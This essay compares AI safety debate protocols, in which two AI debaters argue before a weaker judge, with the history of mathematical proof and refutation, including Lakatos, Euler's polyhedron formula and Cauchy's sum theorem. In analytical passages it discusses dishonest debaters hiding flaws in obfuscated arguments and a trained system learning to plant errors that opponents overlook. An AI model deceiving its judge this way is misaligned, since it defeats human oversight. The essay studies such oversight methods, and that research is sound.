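# What the History of Mathematical Proof and Refutation Suggests about Debate Protocols

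## How a debate protocol works and what it assumes

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two AI systems argue about a claim before a judge, who has less ability or less time than they do and decides who wins. AI safety researchers study such protocols because they expect AI systems to produce work that no person can check in full, such as a very large program or a proof of several thousand pages. A person might still be able to settle a dispute about one small piece of that work, provided that a second AI system with a reason to find fault has picked out the right piece. If the rules are good, the honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, should win.

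Mathematicians have had a similar exchange for centuries. Somebody publishes a proof, and others look for a counterexample or a step that fails. Usually it eventually becomes clear who was right, though some wrong proofs went unrefuted for decades.

### Proofs, gaps and counterexamples

A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. A proof is a list of lines ending in the statement, where each line follows from earlier lines or from theorems already proved. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes a similar description and treats it as an ideal. Proofs ultimately rest on axioms, which are starting statements that need no proof. A lemma is a smaller statement proved on the way to a bigger one. Published proofs skip most of the lines because expert readers can fill them in, or believe they can.

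In the argument "11 is odd, so 11 is prime", both statements are true, but the second does not follow from the first, which makes the step a gap. The argument relies on a hidden lemma, an unstated assumption, that every odd number above 1 is prime. This lemma is false, since 9 is odd and 9 = 3 × 3.

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom, the philosopher Imre Lakatos named two kinds of objection. A local counterexample refutes a lemma, whether or not the main claim is true. The number 9 is one, because it refutes a lemma in the argument above even though 11 is still prime. A global counterexample refutes the main claim itself. For example, the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The conjecture is therefore false, whatever argument was given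 for it.

A global counterexample can also be consistent with every line of a proof. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that the lines then do not establish the conclusion, and that the proof must depend on a hidden lemma, which the counterexample also refutes. Someone who knows that such a lemma exists is still far from identifying it.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. The systems learn by self-play, in which copies of one system debate each other repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that wins. After training, the system can answer questions directly,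 without a debate.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says the best place is Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate therefore stays short, following a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both players are strong, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

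The debate protocol depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this claim explicitly and regard it as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting.

A theorem exists for an idealised version of debate, in which the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). The algorithm can settle only fairly easy questions alone, but with two perfect debaters it can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so takes astronomically long.

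Counting primes shows how a debate protocol works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. The rules require her to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number and, apart from some addition along the way, does nothing else.

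Perfect play requires Bob to know the true count for every range that Alice names. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, adds that self-play is not guaranteed to produce good play and that people may be poor judges of even the smallest disputed point.

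### Pointing to one step

The idea looks most natural when applied to a mathematical proof, an example Irving and colleagues discuss. The proof is thousands of pages long, and the judge knows nothing about the subject. One debater names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake. The other defends it, and they continue until the dispute has narrowed to an inference so simple that the judge can check it without understanding all the words. Because the attacker has called this lemma the first mistake, they cannot switch to another if the defence holds.

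The simplest protocol of this kind comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives it in three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole argument, every step of it.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and rules on it alone. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

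If every line of an argument is sound, its last line is true. So an argument for a false claim has at least one faulty line, and an opponent who can find it wins the debate.

Here is a ten-line case. Alice claims that √4 is irrational, in other words that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The claim is plainly false, since √4 = 2, and that makes it easier to watch what happens. She writes:

1. Suppose √4 = p/q, where p and q are positive whole numbers.
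2. Cancel common factors, so that no number above 1 divides both p and q.
3. Squaring both sides and multiplying by q² gives p² = 4q².
4. So 4 divides p².
5. Whenever 4 divides the square of a whole number, 4 divides the number itself.
6. So 4 divides p, and p = 4k for some whole number k.
7. Putting 4k for p in line 3 gives 16k² = 4q², so q² = 4k².
8. So 4 divides q².
9. By line 5, 4 divides q.
10. Now 4 divides both p and q, which contradicts line 2, so no such fraction exists.

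Bob points to line 5. The judge, who need not have read anything else, tries a few small numbers and soon finds that 2 is a counterexample, because 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. Line 5 is therefore false, and Bob wins.

Bob had to challenge the line where the error enters. Line 6 is also false for the actual fraction, p = 2 and q = 1, but it follows from lines 4 and 5. If Bob had challenged it, a judge who asks only whether a line follows from earlier ones would have ruled for Alice.

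Replacing 4 with 2 throughout the same ten lines, and adjusting the arithmetic in line 7, gives the classical proof that √2 is irrational, in which every line is sound. With 12 in place of 4, line 5 fails again, because 12 divides 36 but not 6. Since √12 is irrational, Alice would lose that debate while defending a true claim, to a counterexample that is local but not global. The protocol protects an honest debater only if, besides being right, she can produce an argument with no faulty lines.

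In exchange, the judge does little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read when a computation consists of elementary logical operations with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob writes the address of one. The judge reads the address, the result at that address and its two inputs, which come to at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation of s operations. For a computation with about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling its length adds one bit.

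The work falls to the debaters instead. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps the judge could follow, so the method works only for arguments short enough to write out that way. Later protocols try to get around this by having the debaters expand only the disputed parts, but these protocols run into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false claims in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

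### Five questions for the historical record

Mathematics came into the discussion through the trouble with such arguments. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Their simplest illustration involved factoring a huge number, and they admitted that a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. They added, in a single sentence, that more realistic cases are harder to tell from honest arguments, and cited incorrect proofs that people had believed for years.

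The history of mathematical proof deserves more attention. A false proof that fooled experts is a long argument with a hidden flaw. Later mathematicians usually established both where the flaw was and whether the claim was true, so we can tell who should have won the debate. We can use five questions to judge how close an episode came to a debate that works.

A debater who can adjust the claim after every objection is very hard to beat. Irving and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns choosing. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the dishonest debater, the figure fell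 to 74.4%.

In mathematics, claims often change for innocent reasons. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of fifty recent papers into the language of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. An AI audit then showed that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem is false. One of these theorems is an inequality that is meant to bound a quantity from above by an expression with a factor of log ℓ. When ℓ = 1, that factor is zero but the quantity is positive, so the inequality fails. Mathematicians call this a slip and read "ℓ at least 2" into the statement, but a judge told to rule on the statement as printed would have to call the theorem false.

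The history of mathematics can help test the 2018 claim about lying and refuting if we ask whether an opponent can find the flaw in a proof with about as much effort as it took to write the proof. Lakatos was doubtful. He thought that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof often takes as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and that it can take decades or even centuries. How the opponent searches also matters. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a proof that several AI reviewers had read without finding anything wrong. The author then asked an AI model to write the paper out for a proof checker, and within about a day this exposed gaps in two of the arguments, both of which the model repaired.

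The protocol above assumes that a flaw can be stated as one step that a judge can rule on. It does not allow a global counterexample, which refutes the conclusion rather than a particular step, even though such a counterexample is very easy to present to a judge. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) collects more than fifteen found in a year of work with GPT Pro, each with something a program can check. Suppose Bob knows that √4 = 2/1 but cannot find anything wrong with lines 1 to 10. He still has to point to a line, and unless he happens to choose line 5, he loses to a false claim. The complaint "this line does not follow" has a different weakness. The author may reply that it does follow and add three more lines, which the judge must then check.

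In theory, the payoff in a debate gives each debater a reason to attack the other's claims. Irving and colleagues describe how this could still fail in training. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Readers of mathematics, by contrast, mostly want to use a theorem and gain little from checking its proof line by line. When a careful person does check, they can find many errors. Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a running list of known cases, quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport on 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written of published papers. By Lamport's count, Bergman had found an error, meaning an incorrect statement that the author believed, in exactly a third of the papers.

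*Does the exchange end in a verdict both sides accept?* A debate needs to settle, and Irving and colleagues say the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. Mathematics has referees but no judge whose ruling binds everybody, so a dispute closes when the author gives in or when nearly everyone else stops listening. Even when both sides agree completely about a proof, they may have no verdict on the claim. Bernstein lists the case of Semyon Alesker, who in 2007 retracted a theorem he had published in 1999 and added that he did not know whether it was true.

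### Where the comparison is weak

Mathematicians rarely argue for something they know to be false, and they tend to change their position when the evidence changes. *Common neighbour conjectures for Saxl graphs fail at every base size* (2026) began as an attempt to prove a conjecture in group theory. A computer search, run as a test, produced counterexamples, and the rest of the project was about those. A debater in the 2018 game who switched sides like this halfway through would lose. The game does not force anyone to lie, since both debaters may pick the same answer, but the protocol has to work even when one of them does. Errors in the mathematical record are mostly honest accidents, whereas a system trained to win could learn which errors opponents overlook and make them on purpose. The history therefore probably understates how well a debater could hide a flaw.

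Self-play has no counterpart in mathematics either, but here the bias may run the other way. A debater in training always faces an opponent of about equal strength whose only task is to respond to its argument. Many false proofs in the historical record never had a reader like that. If one stood for thirty years, part of the reason may be that nobody tried very hard to refute it for most of that time, and a debate protocol would fix that problem.

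Some errors in published mathematics have not been found. Bernstein warns that his list is not comprehensive, and *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes incorrect proofs of correct statements as too abundant to catalogue. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated search for errors over more than 65,000 mathematics papers and reported rates of 6.1% in category theory and 11.4% in dynamical systems. Those figures exclude any mistakes the software missed. Undiscovered errors also distort estimates of how long errors last. A mistake published fifty years ago that will take another century to find is still accepted as a theorem and is missing from the histories, so averages over the known cases are too short.

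## Euler's polyhedron formula: counterexamples that changed the claim

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square-based pyramid has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, and 5 − 8 + 5 is also 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this pattern and announced it in a letter to his friend Christian Goldbach on 14 November 1750. He claimed that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. *The Polyhedral Formula* quotes him as stating this for "every solid enclosed by plane faces".

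Taken literally, Euler's claim is false, though it holds for the ordinary solids he had in mind. Mathematicians argued for most of the nineteenth century about whether the exceptions counted. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, published as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976, is about that argument. His imaginary pupils take positions that real mathematicians had taken, and he gives the names and dates in footnotes.

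Euler checked the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids but admitted in 1750 that he had no strict proof. A year later he offered a proof in which he removed corners from a solid until only a triangular pyramid was left. Lakatos thought nothing was wrong with this proof, but *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (2007) disputes this. Most of the later argument was about a different proof, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811.

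### Cauchy's proof

Lakatos's teacher presents the proof with a hollow polyhedron of thin rubber. For the cube it goes like this:

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table without tearing it. The edges may bend, but the only number that changes is F, which drops by one. The total should therefore now be 1, and for the cube it is: 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
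3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. At the end there is a single triangle, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The total was therefore 1 all along after the first cut, and 2 before it.

The third step can fail even for the cube. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the total falls to 0. This is a local counterexample because it refutes the step but not the formula, which still holds for the cube. Removing only triangles on the outer boundary does not fully repair the step. Lakatos gives an order in which the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles with a total of 6 − 6 + 2 = 2.

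The step needs an order of removal that avoids such accidents. Cauchy told his readers to choose a suitable triangle each time and thought that they always could. They can if the network came from a polyhedron that flattens as step 1 requires, but according to Lakatos, H. Reichardt was the first to prove this, in 1941. For 130 years, an opponent could have correctly pointed out a gap in step 3 without casting doubt on the formula.

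### Solids that break the formula

Other objections do refute the formula. The simplest uses a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. The outer and inner surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Step 1 fails because cutting out a face opens only one of the two surfaces, so the other stays closed and cannot lie flat. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published this example in 1812–13. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, which contained translucent crystals with other crystals inside.

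A picture frame made of four bars with slanted joints at the corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Its surface is in one piece, yet step 1 fails again, because after one face is removed, the rest still wraps around the hole in the middle and can't be flattened. If the frame were made of rubber, it would inflate into a ring rather than a ball, as a cube would. Lhuilier also published this counterexample.

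A tetrahedron, or triangular pyramid, has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge share that edge and its two ends, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. If they touch only at a vertex, the total is 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. In both cases step 1 fails because removing a face opens one tetrahedron and leaves the other closed. Lhuilier missed these pairs, and the mineralogist Johann Hessel found them in 1832.

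The twelve faces of the small stellated dodecahedron are pentagrams (five-pointed stars drawn with five straight lines) that pass through one another. The solid has 12 vertices and 30 edges, so the total is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Replacing each pentagram with an ordinary rubber pentagon that has the same neighbours shows why step 1 fails. The result is a closed surface with four tunnels, which is even harder to flatten than the frame. Johannes Kepler described this solid in 1619, and Louis Poinsot pointed out in print in 1809, two years before Cauchy's proof, that the formula fails for it.

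All of these fail at step 1. A small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face passes step 1, but the resulting solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, so V − E + F = 3. The top face of the larger cube is now a square ring. A line drawn from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary does not cut the ring in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face, and step 2 fails.

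Lakatos's pupils also discuss a cylinder, which has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces (top, bottom and side), so V − E + F is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. Few people would call it a polyhedron, but it satisfies every definition the class has adopted by then. It also satisfies every step of the proof as stated. It can be stretched flat once its bottom is removed. Step 2 requires every diagonal to split a face, which is vacuously true because a solid without vertices has no diagonals. The proof needs a hidden lemma, that the faces can be divided into triangles. An opponent who presents the cylinder has refuted the claim, but to attack the proof they must identify this missing lemma.

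### Four replies to a counterexample

One pupil wants to give up the formula after the first counterexample. Lakatos names four ways of keeping some version of it.

Monster-barring means redefining a term so that the awkward case no longer falls under it. Ernest de Jonquières did this repeatedly in 1890. He argued that the hollow cube is two polyhedra, because a point cannot travel from one surface to the other. To exclude the picture frame, he required that through any given point there be a plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Lakatos notes that this also excludes some dented solids for which the formula is true. Ludwig Schläfli had gone further in 1852, saying that the star solid was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy V − E + F = 2. If satisfying the formula is part of the definition, nothing can refute the formula, and it gives no information about polyhedra.

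Exception-barring means restricting the theorem. Lhuilier excluded solids with cavities, tunnels or ring-shaped faces, and he and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed that the list was complete, but Hessel's joined tetrahedra were another exception. A more cautious mathematician could restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true for all of them, but this restriction also excludes many dented solids for which it holds, and it can be chosen without reading the proof.

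Monster-adjustment means reinterpreting a case until it fits. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* explains that counting the points of the star solid's twelve pentagrams as 60 separate triangles gives the solid 32 vertices and 90 edges, so 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. In 1863, Ludwig Matthiessen used the method on every counterexample. He claimed that the cube with a smaller cube on top has hidden edges across its ring-shaped face. Two such edges divide the ring into two faces, so 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. Poinsot seems to have come around to this approach. In 1858 he declared the formula true for all polyhedra, including star-shaped ones, without mentioning that he had argued the opposite in 1809.

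Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, which turns the failed step of the proof into a condition of the theorem. The theorem then covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after one face is removed. This condition excludes the hollow cube, the frame, the joined tetrahedra and the star solid, but keeps the dented solids that a restriction to convex polyhedra would exclude. The cube with a cube on top refutes the new version, so the class in Lakatos's dialogue adds a second condition, that a diagonal of a face always cuts the face in two.

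The logician Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, restated this in ordinary logic. The claim is that everything with property A also has property B. The proof lists further properties, A₁ to Aₙ, which everything with A supposedly has and which together supposedly guarantee B. Suppose an object c has A but not B. It may lack one of the listed properties, as the hollow cube does. If it has them all, the list does not guarantee B, and the proof needs another property, Aₙ₊₁, which c lacks. In either case, the improved theorem requires the missing property as well as A.

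The counterexample alone does not determine which condition to add to the theorem. One of Lakatos's pupils points out that the cylinder also refutes the lemma "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges". Adding that lemma as a condition would exclude both the cylinder and the cube. To find a useful condition, someone has to work out what the proof relies on.

### A formula for solids with tunnels

Solids that meet the flattening condition inflate into a ball. To explain the others, Lakatos draws on an 1879 paper by Reinhold Hoppe. If the picture frame is made of soft clay, cutting through one corner joint turns it into a bent bar, which would inflate into a ball. The cut duplicates the four vertices and four edges around the joint and exposes two new faces, so the bar's total is 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. The cut raised the total by 2, so the uncut frame's total must have been 0.

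A solid with g tunnels needs g cuts, so V − E + F = 2 − 2g. The cube has g = 0 and the frame has g = 1. The star solid, with its pentagrams treated as pentagons, has g = 4, so V − E + F = −6.

The same reasoning explains a case that lists of exceptions get wrong. Suppose the frame has no joints, so that its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. Its total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, as the formula requires, because the tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each of the two rings raises it by 1. Lhuilier's list would still exclude the frame twice, for the tunnel and for the rings.

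Henri Poincaré's treatment, which he began to publish in 1893, does not require flattening the polyhedron. In modern terms, it counts loops made of edges. If a surface is in one piece, V − 1 edges are enough to connect all its vertices without forming a loop. Each further edge adds one independent loop, meaning one that is not a combination of earlier ones, so there are E − V + 1 independent loops. The cube has 12 − 8 + 1 = 5. Each face fills in the loop around it. The cube has six faces, but the loop around the sixth is a combination of the other five, because the six faces together close up the surface. The faces therefore fill in F − 1 = 5 independent loops, which is all of them. Setting E − V + 1 equal to F − 1 gives V − E + F = 2.

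The picture frame has 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent loops, and its faces fill in only 15. Of the remaining two, one goes around a bar and the other goes around the hole. Each tunnel leaves two such loops unfilled, which gives the 2g in the formula.

In general, V − E + F equals the number of separate pieces, minus the number of unfilled loops, plus the number of independent closed surfaces. That gives 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 for the hollow cube and 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 for the joined tetrahedra, neither of which the formula with g covers. The rule still requires that no face has a hole in it, which is the condition from step 2.

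### How far the history matches the classroom

The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue doubt all three steps of the proof before they see any global counterexample, and they use each new counterexample to examine the proof. Real mathematicians were much slower to do this, as Lakatos's footnotes show. Lhuilier's paper gave a proof in one part and listed exceptions in another. J. C. Becker was the first to point out that Cauchy's proof assumes, without saying so, that every polyhedron can be flattened. That was in 1869, more than half a century after Lhuilier published the picture-frame counterexample.

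Mathematicians also repeatedly overlooked known counterexamples. August Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 claimed to prove the formula for all polyhedra. Hessel rediscovered several of Lhuilier's exceptions in 1832 and learned of Lhuilier's paper just after submitting his own. He decided not to withdraw it because recent authors were still ignoring the exceptions, including Crelle, who edited the journal Hessel had submitted to. In 1890 Jonquières still maintained that Cauchy's 1811 proof should have ended all doubt about the formula.

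Cauchy knew the star solids well, and Grünbaum, in *Polygons*, credits him with proving that Poinsot's four regular ones are the only ones. Yet in 1812 Cauchy stated Euler's formula for any polyhedron. Later historians, including Ernst Steinitz, wrote that he had meant only convex solids. Lakatos rejected this as an attempt to spare a great mathematician an elementary mistake. He pointed out that Cauchy restricted three other theorems in the same paper to convex solids, but not this one.

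The classroom differs most from the history in its treatment of the general formula. In the classroom, the formula comes near the end, after much analysis of the proof. Lhuilier already had a version of it in 1812–13, which starts from 2, adds 2 for each cavity, subtracts 2 for each tunnel and adds 1 for each polygon drawn inside a face. He found it by trying to account for his exceptions. He could not prove the part about tunnels, and the rule fails in some cases, for example when it is unclear how many tunnels a branching system contains. Still, the way he found it is evidence against the idea that better formulas come mainly from studying failed steps in a proof. Analysing the proof did more to establish when the formula is true and why.

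Lakatos knew he was tidying up the history. One pupil says that the original concept of a polyhedron covered only solids that obey the formula, and that the critics therefore stretched the word and refuted something nobody had claimed. Lakatos concedes in a footnote that this is false, because Kepler's star solids came before the formula, and adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". When historians complain, his defenders reply that he was explaining how theories change, and that readers can check the real sequence in the footnotes. That is a fair defence of the book, but it means the pupils' speed and good faith are not evidence about how mathematicians behave.

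### Objections to Lakatos's account

Feferman admired the case study but thought Lakatos had made far too much of it. Several of the ten objections in Feferman's paper are about how much of mathematics the method covers. Lakatos dated the method's discovery to the 1840s, which leaves most earlier progress unexplained. Group theory and linear algebra grew because mathematicians looked for concepts to organise what they already knew, not because somebody had found a counterexample. Lakatos also says little about where a first proof comes from.

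Another objection is that every conjecture Lakatos discusses has the form "everything with property A has property B", which a single counterexample can refute. Many theorems instead claim that something exists, such as "there is a regular polygon with 17 sides that can be drawn with ruler and compass". One example would prove such a claim, but refuting it takes a general argument. The easy refutations in the polyhedron story are therefore a poor guide to disputes about whether something exists.

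Feferman also denied that the guessing goes on for ever. He argued that proofs reach resting points, after which mathematicians may generalise a result but no longer need to repair it. *Polishing Euler's Gem*, the notes for a mathematician's talk in 2018, likewise set out to refute the idea that theorems never reach a final form. Euler's formula supports both, since mathematicians no longer dispute it once its conditions are spelled out, and the proof checker Mizar has verified a proof of it. Lakatos had partly allowed for this. The teacher in his dialogue says that the method belongs mainly to young, growing theories and that proofs in mature ones may not improve anything.

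Definitions have been slower to settle. Grünbaum argued that A. L. F. Meister's general definition of a polygon, from 1770, was right, but that Poinsot's wrong definition of 1809 prevailed. Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg point out in *Kneebone and Lakatos* that the logician G. T. Kneebone had already published a philosophy of mathematics similar to Lakatos's in articles of 1955 and 1957, which were then forgotten.

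### The exchange as a dialogue game

In *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation* (2017), Pease, Lawrence and colleagues turned Lakatos's classroom discussion into a formal game with rules for who may say what and when. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes the model as fully implemented in software. Among other moves, a player can offer a counterexample, exclude a case from the claim, reject it as a monster, or reinterpret it to fit the claim. The program represents arguments as points in a diagram, with an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks.

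The hollow cube is a counterexample to Euler's claim. One reply is that it is two polyhedra, which restores the claim. But if a polyhedron is any solid with flat faces, that reply fails and the claim falls again. A diagram of these attacks shows which argument answers which, but it cannot settle which definition is right. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) notes that the game has no strict rules, meaning rules under which one statement always follows from another, and that the players can swap roles.

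The debate protocols in the first section, by contrast, require each side to defend its answer to the end. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) discusses the philosopher Erik Krabbe's suggestion that proving usually begins as an inquiry, in which people work together on a question that none of them has prejudged. Swapping roles makes sense in an inquiry, because someone who has just found a counterexample is often well placed to suggest what the theorem should have said.

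Suppose Alice and Bob debate Euler's claim as he worded it. Bob describes the hollow cube, the judge counts 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and Bob wins. The judge has reached the correct verdict in a minute, but has not learned that the formula holds for every convex solid, or that the total falls by 2 with each tunnel. Bob gains nothing by mentioning these facts, and Alice cannot recover by proposing a better theorem, because she has committed to this one. If the rules let her revise her claim, she could just as easily exclude one counterexample after another, as Jonquières did.

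A yes-or-no verdict also misses objections that show that a theorem is true but too narrow. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* explains Lakatos's term for these objections, "heuristic" counterexamples. Once the theorem is restricted to solids that can be flattened, the picture frame no longer contradicts it. The frame is still the best reason to look for a more general formula, but a judge ruling on whether the theorem is true should ignore it.

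Debaters could instead answer an open question, which the 2018 proposal allows. If somebody asks how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, V − E + F = 2 − 2g is a better answer than V − E + F = 2 and should win. One of Lakatos's pupils says this was the real problem from the start, and that the class met the solids with a total of 2 first only by accident. Most mathematicians after Cauchy asked which solids satisfy the formula, and a judge in 1811 would probably have asked the same. A series of yes-or-no debates, each about a corrected version of the last claim, could also have reached the general formula, but somebody would have had to write each correction, and neither debater would have been rewarded for doing so.

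## Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions: a counterexample without a diagnosis

An infinite series is a sum with no last term, such as 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which converges to 2. A series converges if the total of its first n terms approaches a fixed number as n grows. If the terms are functions of a variable x, the series has a separate sum for each x. In his 1821 textbook, *Cours d'analyse*, Cauchy claimed that if such a series converges and every term is continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps), then the sum is continuous too.

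In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel published a series for which this fails. Nobody explained which step of Cauchy's proof was at fault until 21 years later, and historians still disagree about whether Cauchy made a mistake at all.

### The proof

Cauchy wanted the sum theorem for his proof of the binomial theorem, which expands (1 + x)^m as an infinite series. He could show that the two sides agree whenever m is a fraction. Every real number has fractions as close to it as you like, so if both sides vary continuously with m, they must agree for every real m. The sum theorem was supposed to guarantee that the series varies continuously.

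A function is continuous, in Cauchy's definition, if an infinitely small change in x produces an infinitely small change in the function. Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, describes the proof, which goes like this:

1. Split the sum s into its first n terms, sₙ, and the remainder, rₙ.
2. Move from x to x + α, where α is very small. The change in s is the change in sₙ plus the change in rₙ.
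3. Since sₙ adds up finitely many continuous functions, its change is small.
4. Since the series converges, rₙ is small at both x and x + α once n is large.
5. So the change in s is small, and s is continuous.

### Abel's exception

Abel's series is sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … . For x between −π and π, its sum is x/2, so at x = 3.1, just below π, the sum is 1.55. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum is 0. The sum repeats every 2π, so at x = 3.2 it is (3.2 − 2π)/2, or about −1.54. Each term is smooth and the series converges everywhere, yet the sum drops by π at every odd multiple of π.

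Euler had obtained the series in the 1750s, decades before Cauchy's theorem, and Joseph Fourier had used it in his 1822 book on heat. Abel mentioned it in a footnote to his paper on the binomial theorem. He wrote that Cauchy's theorem seemed to him to have exceptions and that many similar series were known, but he did not mention any step of the proof.

### The hidden lemma in numbers

A simpler series, x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … for x from 0 to 1, shows what goes wrong. The first n terms add up to xⁿ, because everything else cancels. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 if x is below 1 but stays at 1 if x = 1. The sum therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, although every term is continuous.

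For x below 1, the size of the remainder after n terms is xⁿ. Getting it under 0.1 takes 22 terms at x = 0.9, 230 terms at x = 0.99 and 2,302 terms at x = 0.999. Every x below 1 has some n that is large enough, but no single n is large enough for all of them.

We can apply Cauchy's proof to the change from x = 1 to x = 0.999. With n = 22, the first part changes by only about 0.02, as step 3 requires, but the remainder at 0.999 is still 0.98. With n = 2,302, the remainder is just under 0.1, as step 4 requires, but the first part changes by 0.9. Step 3 requires α to be small enough for a fixed n, while step 4 requires n to be large enough for a fixed α, and in this series no choice of n and α satisfies both.

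The hidden lemma is that a single n makes the remainder small at every x in the neighbourhood. Mathematicians now call this property uniform convergence. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every margin of error ε > 0, there is an N such that the remainder after n terms is smaller than ε for every n > N and every x in the interval. In ordinary convergence, N may depend on x.

With this condition added, the proof works. We first choose n so that the remainder is below ε/3 everywhere in the interval, and then choose α so small that sₙ changes by less than ε/3. The two remainders and the change in sₙ then total less than ε. The simple series above converges uniformly from 0 to 0.9, so its sum is continuous there. For example, n = 22 brings the remainder below 0.1 for every x in that interval.

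### From Abel to Cauchy's revision

Abel needed continuity only for a particular kind of series, so he replaced Cauchy's theorem with one of his own. Suppose that v₀ + v₁δ + v₂δ² + … converges, where δ is a fixed positive number and each v is a continuous function of x. Abel claimed that v₀ + v₁α + v₂α² + … is then a continuous function of x for any positive α less than δ. His proof used a quantity θ(x), defined for each x as the largest of infinitely many numbers. Sørensen explains that the proof does not rule out θ(x) growing without limit as x approaches the point where Abel wanted to prove continuity.

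The replacement is false. Let δ = 1 and α = ½, and let vₙ be zero except for a narrow spike of height 2ⁿ at x = 1/n, with no two spikes overlapping. At most one term is nonzero at any x, so the series converges. Setting α = ½ reduces every spike to height 1. The new sum is 1 at x = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but 0 at x = 0, so it is not continuous there. Abel knew that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions and still made a very similar mistake, using a bound for each x where he needed a single bound for all x.

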